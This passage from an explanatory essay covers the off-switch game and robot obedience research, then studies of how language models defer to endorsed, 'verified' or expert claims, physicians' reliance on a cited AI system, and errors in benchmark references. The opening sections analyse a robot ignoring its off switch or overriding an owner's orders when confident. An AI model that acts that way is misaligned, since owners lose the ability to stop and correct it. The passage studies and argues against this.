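Now suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p.

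| Robot's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

When the stakes are equal, this is the same as the deferral rule, because the robot leaves the decision to the person when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people make small mistakes more often than large ones. The robot has more reason to leave the switch alone when it is less sure what the person wants, and less reason when the person makes more mistakes. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error is a reason to ignore the switch.

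The argument therefore depends on the robot's estimates of its own errors and the person's. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent confident when it should be 60 per cent confident, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts, but acting is actually worth 2 and waiting 5.5. The robot can also make this mistake by underestimating the person. If it is rightly 90 per cent confident but believes that the person errs 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, it will act when it should wait.

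### When disobedience pays

The off-switch game has a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The person has fixed preferences and is more likely to order a better action than a worse one, but occasionally makes mistakes. The robot can infer these preferences from all the past orders and act on them instead of following the latest order.

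"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that properly infers their preferences from their orders can do better than one that follows every order. To do so, it must sometimes disobey. The person's mistakes vary from order to order while their preferences don't, so a long series of orders is better evidence of what they want than the most recent one.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what the person cares about and how often they make mistakes. Suppose the owner tells a system each morning to run the press fast or slow, and says "slow" on one day in five. Perhaps he always wants it fast and sometimes gives the wrong order. Or perhaps he wants it slow on days when people are working on the floor below, and the system has no record of who is there. His orders look the same to the system in both cases, but the best policy is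 different:

| Policy | Right speed if he always wants "fast" | Right speed if he wants "slow" when people are below |
|---|---|---|
| Follow every order | 80% of days | 100% of days |
| Always run the press fast | 100% of days | 80% of days |
| Ask him to confirm each "slow" | 98% of days | 98% of days |

A system whose model leaves out the people below will treat "slow" as a mistake and override the owner on the days when it matters. The last row assumes he answers the system's question correctly nine times in ten. Asking then gives nearly all the benefit of disobedience, and the system doesn't have to identify which explanation is right, though asking takes some of the owner's time.

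Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. A model with unnecessary features does less damage, because the robot takes longer to become confident and obeys more often in the meantime. They also suggest detecting a bad model by checking how many early orders the robot would have disobeyed. A robot with a good model should agree with most of them, since it has little other evidence about what the person wants. If it would have disobeyed many, it should suspect its model and keep obeying. They conclude that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

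### Doubting a belief and overriding a decision

The system can give the engineer's belief that "the floor is sound" as little weight as her record deserves. Whether to install the press is the owner's decision. If he says "don't install the press", the system may think his reasons are wrong, but an estimate of how often he is wrong doesn't settle whether it may install the press anyway.

Decisions depend on what people value as well as on the facts. A building owner who accepts that a floor has a 97 per cent chance of holding may still refuse the risk. The system would be wrong to treat his refusal as a mistaken estimate of the floor's strength. Similarly, if a patient declines an operation, the doctor has no right to operate even if she is better at predicting the outcome.

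An owner most needs the power to stop a system when the system is confidently wrong. If the system obeys "stop" only when its own calculations favour stopping, a mistake in those calculations can also make it ignore the command. Christensen's independence requirement rules out the same circularity in disagreements.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can correct them. If the system gives a hurried engineer too much weight, it reports 71 per cent instead of 39, and someone can still notice before the press arrives. If it wrongly overrides the owner, he may find out only after the floor has failed. Copies of the system in a thousand factories would also share its faulty model, so they could all wrongly override their owners in the same situation, whereas a thousand owners are less likely to all make the same mistake.

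However, Milli and colleagues show that obedience can make outcomes worse, and people in authority sometimes give terrible orders. Authority also has limits. A factory owner isn't entitled to endanger the workers, and an engineer the owner hired to assess a floor can't order the system to pay her invoice. If the system declines to help with a dangerous order, it intrudes much less than if it takes control to stop the person, who can still act without its help.

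These considerations suggest different responses to different messages:

| Message | Effect on the system's estimates | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: "The floor is sound." | Raises the chance that the floor is sound, by an amount that depends on her record and the time she had | Report the new probability |
| Owner: "Stop the installation." | May show that he knows or wants something the system missed | Stop, then explain any disagreement |
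| Owner: "Install it anyway." | Says little about the floor unless he has new evidence | State the risk, ask him to confirm, and decline if it would endanger others |

The second row assumes that stopping is safe. That is usually true for a press that hasn't been installed yet, but stopping a system that controls a patient's ventilator could harm the patient. Its designers have to decide in advance who may order it to stop and what it should do while someone confirms the order.

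## How language models respond to experts' claims

An AI system that uses the combination rule needs the engineer's record as numbers, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, usually gets only a sentence such as "my engineer says the floor will hold". Its training determines how much that sentence affects its answer. Researchers measure this effect by adding such sentences to questions whose answers they know.

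### The rank of the endorser

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They gave the models each question first on its own, and then with one line added after it in which somebody endorsed an option. In medicine, the endorser was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Each rank endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another.

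Endorsements from higher-ranked people generally had more influence. On its own, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 per cent of one set of medical exam questions correctly. This rose to 92 per cent when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19 per cent when a physician endorsed a wrong one. It fell only to 52 per cent when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The model also became more confident when it adopted the physician's wrong answer.

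These figures don't show that the model deferred too much, because the physician was wrong in every trial behind the 19 per cent. If physicians are right on a share r of such questions, the model's accuracy with their endorsements is 92r + 19(1 − r) per cent. This exceeds 54 per cent when r is above about 48 per cent, so listening would help if real physicians are right more often than that. The experiment didn't specify how often each rank is right, so there is no correct amount of deference to compare with the model's.

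Some models' responses to junior endorsers are harder to defend. On the same questions, two of Google's Gemma models did 8 and 9 percentage points worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. Turning away from an answer because a student endorsed it makes sense only if students pick the right option less often than a typical wrong one.

Mammen and colleagues also changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in several styles, without naming any speaker. They then subtracted the average activations for the least expert style from those for the most expert, which gave them a direction that represents sounding like an expert. When they subtracted this direction while a model was answering, wrong endorsements from physicians misled the model less. They report this test only for wrong endorsements,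 so it doesn't show how much less correct endorsements would help.

The study has other limits. Its largest models had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the most capable models may behave differently. The researchers read each answer from the model's output probabilities, so even the models built to reason at length wrote out no reasoning. On the algebra questions, which had five options, the models were right only 18 to 36 per cent of the time without help. Models that scored close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing could lose little accuracy by following a professor.

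### Verified sources and expert users

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that most models respond much more strongly to a cited source than to a user who claims to be an expert. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. In one version the note cited "the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be an expert in the field and to be pretty sure.

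The verified-source note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers that seven of the models had got right without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed fewer than 1 per cent. The table shows how far each kind of note raised the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models:

| Model | Verified source | User who claims expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
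| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Two other models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-2, responded about as strongly to the user as to the source.

Grok-4.20 was right about 91 per cent of the time without a note. If its mistakes and a source's are independent, then by the odds formula for disagreements it should defer only to a source that is right more often than that. The word "verified" may suggest such a source, but anyone can type it. In the five open models, the researchers also varied the note's wording. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified" had the most, although neither note contained evidence.

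Kumar and Chopra then asked whether models process the two kinds of endorsement in the same way. They found one direction in the activations that distinguishes source notes from neutral prompts, and another that distinguishes user claims from neutral prompts. To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, they computed

h − (h·v)v,

where h·v measures how far h points along v. In three open models, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points. Removing the user direction cut it by at most 11, although the two directions were almost parallel. In a separate test, the researchers shifted activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern without changing the text. This closed 55 to 61 per cent of the gap between the models' responses to sources and to users.

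Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to reduce its deference to documents. Developers also train models to rank instructions, so that a web page can't override the user's orders. Kumar and Chopra point out that this training doesn't settle which factual claims a model should believe. A model could ignore a page's instruction to approve the press and still accept the page's false figure for the strength of the floor.

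Removing a related direction, for authority in general, reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of the five open models. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether those models could still benefit from correct sources. They found no loss of accuracy on general knowledge and arithmetic, but their samples were too small to rule out losses of 6 to 14 points. They also chose many of their settings because they produced the largest effects, so a new test might find smaller effects.

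### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, avoided the problem of unknown reliability by telling models how accurate the source was. Each question had four options. The prompt described a predictor that names the right option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If an option is right, the predictor names it with probability r, and if it is wrong, with probability (1 − r)/3. Hearing the prediction should therefore change the log-odds of the named option by

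ln[3r/(1 − r)].

At an accuracy of 25 per cent the predictor is only guessing, and the change should be zero. Below 25 per cent it should be negative. The researchers sampled each model's answer to each question hundreds of times, with and without the prediction, and measured the actual change:

| Stated accuracy | Correct change in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
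| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Both models hardly used the stated accuracy. A change of 2.70 in log-odds would raise an option's probability from 50 to 94 per cent, even though the predictor is only guessing. Qwen's response to the 95 per cent predictor was almost exactly right, but only because it responded strongly to every predictor. Gemma gave bad predictors too much weight and good ones too little.

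In other tests the source was a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, but the dog still raised the log-odds of the option it endorsed by at least 2 on average in these two models. Even "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by 0.44. A model's average response to each source was about the same whether the model was initially doubtful or fairly confident. Bayes' theorem requires this for a source of fixed reliability, but the responses were the wrong size.

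These are very small models, which the researchers chose because the method needs so many samples. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested larger ones with descriptions in words. A model first answered a yes-or-no question about a medical abstract, a scientific claim or a contract, with the relevant text in front of it. The researchers then told it that another AI assistant, specialised in the field, disagreed. The table shows how often models reversed their answers:

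| Model | Expert who "may be wrong" | Expert | Expert with a track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% |
| Grok-4.5 | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 9.2% | 13.6% | 15.2% |

The larger models move in the right direction when the description of the expert changes. The table can't show whether they move by the right amount, because it counts reversals, not changes in probability.

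### When changing an answer pays

Tang and Lin also work out when a model gains by reconsidering. Let a be the share of its first answers that are right. If it changes a share h of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by

(1 − a)b − ah.

This is positive only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For example, a model that starts at 90 per cent accuracy has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

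In one test, GPT-4o-mini initially got 91.8 per cent of its answers right. When an expert disagreed and gave a short argument, it corrected 70 per cent of its errors but also abandoned 27.7 per cent of its right answers. The corrections raised its accuracy by 5.7 points and the abandoned answers lowered it by 25.4, for a net loss of almost 20 points. In the main test, where the expert gave no argument, all five models lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy. In a smaller test of four newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 lost no accuracy, and it hardly ever changed its answer.

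As with the physician's wrong endorsements, the design makes deference look worse than it would be in practice. The expert always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. A real specialist would usually agree with a model that is right 92 per cent of the time. The comparison with an anonymous assistant avoids this problem because the expert and the assistant gave the same answer. When they also gave the same argument, calling the source an expert raised reversals by 4 to 6 points in three models and by about 2 points on average in the four newer ones.

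### Experts who were in a hurry

These experiments varied the expert's rank, the description of the source or the source's overall accuracy. None of them gave a model information about how long the expert had worked or how hard the problem was, so they can't show whether a model would treat an engineer's ten-minute verdict differently from one that took her a day.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compare human experts with other language models as sources. They say the study measures models' sensitivity to how the prompt describes a source, not whether models can learn a source's reliability. The endorsements agreed with the reference answers at random, and the models had no series of past cases from which to learn who was usually right.

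The closest evidence comes from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), in which models were told about an informant with a good record of forecasts. The record was the same in every version, but some versions said the informant relied on a measuring post and others said a spirit had provided the forecasts. Every model gave the informant less weight on questions about nature when the forecasts were attributed to the spirit. For two of the models, relying on intuition reduced the informant's weight by about as much. So models can take account of how someone reached a judgement, and they might give less weight to an engineer who says she is going by feel.

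That discount isn't always correct, because a record built up by the same method already reflects how good the method is.

A direct test would be easy to design. Suppose engineers judge 85 per cent of floors correctly in ten minutes and 99 per cent in a day, with the same accuracy for sound and weak floors. The verdict "sound" should raise the log-odds that the floor is sound by 1.73 after ten minutes and by 4.60 after a day. Researchers could give a model these accuracy records, vary only the time the engineer spent, and check whether its answers shift by these amounts. They could run the same test with floors that are easy or hard to judge. If the model responds only to the words "structural engineer", its answers would shift by the same amount in every case.

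### Physicians who read citations

People also respond to signs of authority when they take advice from a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians who each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering a question alone, each physician saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

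Average accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 77 per cent of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34 per cent of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

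Following the citations was reasonable up to a point. CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supporting citation, and on 66 per cent of the others. The physicians would even have done better by deferring more. The table covers the 219 cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

| Citations | Physicians' final answers that were right | Right if they had always copied CORA |
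|---|---|---|
| At least one seemed supportive | 101 of 144 | 121 of 144 |
| None seemed supportive | 40 of 75 | 50 of 75 |

The physicians could not have known this in advance, and if they had always copied CORA, they would have lost all 48 of the right answers they gave where it was wrong. Someone who has to catch the system's errors needs a better signal than whether a passage appears to support the answer, because a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct. Similarly, an engineer could attach the press's data sheet to her verdict without having used the sheet to reach it.

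The evidence that citations weaken resistance to wrong answers is only suggestive, because it rests on 48 decisions. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues did not test CORA without citations, and some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from the physicians thinking about each question a second time.

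### Errors in the experts' own answers

All these studies count an answer as right if it matches a reference answer, usually one that experts wrote or checked, but these reference answers aren't certain either. Tang and Lin found that in 48 of their 800 contract questions, the excerpt left out some of the text that the annotators had relied on, so a model could read the excerpt correctly and still disagree with the reference answer. Excluding these questions hardly changed their results.

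Audits have found larger problems in two well-known tests of AI systems. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. The other test, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well models repair software by running tests on the result. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems from the test that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

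OpenAI audited problems on which models often failed, so the second figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 problems it audited were 27.6 per cent of the set, and the flawed ones it found make up about 16 per cent of the set. References are more often faulty on questions where a capable model disagrees with them.

To see why, suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong and a model is right on a share a of the questions. Assume that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give different wrong answers. They then disagree whenever the reference is wrong, and also whenever the reference is right and the model is wrong. The chance that the reference is wrong, given a disagreement, is

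e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)].

The table takes e as 10 per cent:

| | Model right 80% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 28% of questions | 14.5% of questions |
| Reference wrong, given a disagreement | 36% | 69% |
| Model right, given a disagreement | 29% | 66% |
| Model's score against the references | 72% | 85.5% |

The second and third rows differ because the model's answer and the reference answer are each sometimes wrong. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always agree, so when the model and the reference disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that it is the reference is 31 per cent for the weaker model and 68 per cent for the stronger.

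As with the combination rule, independence is the assumption most likely to fail, partly because a model that has learned from experts may repeat their mistakes. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference, there is no disagreement to investigate. If the stronger model repeats half of the reference's errors and is still right on 95 per cent of the other questions, the chance that the reference is wrong in a disagreement falls from 69 to 53 per cent.

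In the last row, developers treat the references as the truth, so a perfect model would score only 90 per cent and a model that copied every expert error would score 100. If developers rewarded the stronger model for matching the references, about two-thirds of the answers they marked wrong would be correct. The same problem affects a system that learns when to defer, because its training records would count an expert as right for repeating a mistake in the reference.

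Rechecking only the disagreements takes much less work than rechecking every question. With 1,000 questions and the stronger model, an independent expert would need to recheck 145, which under the original assumptions would include all 100 with wrong reference answers. This expert should not see either answer first, and should have more time than whoever wrote the reference answer if haste might have caused the error.
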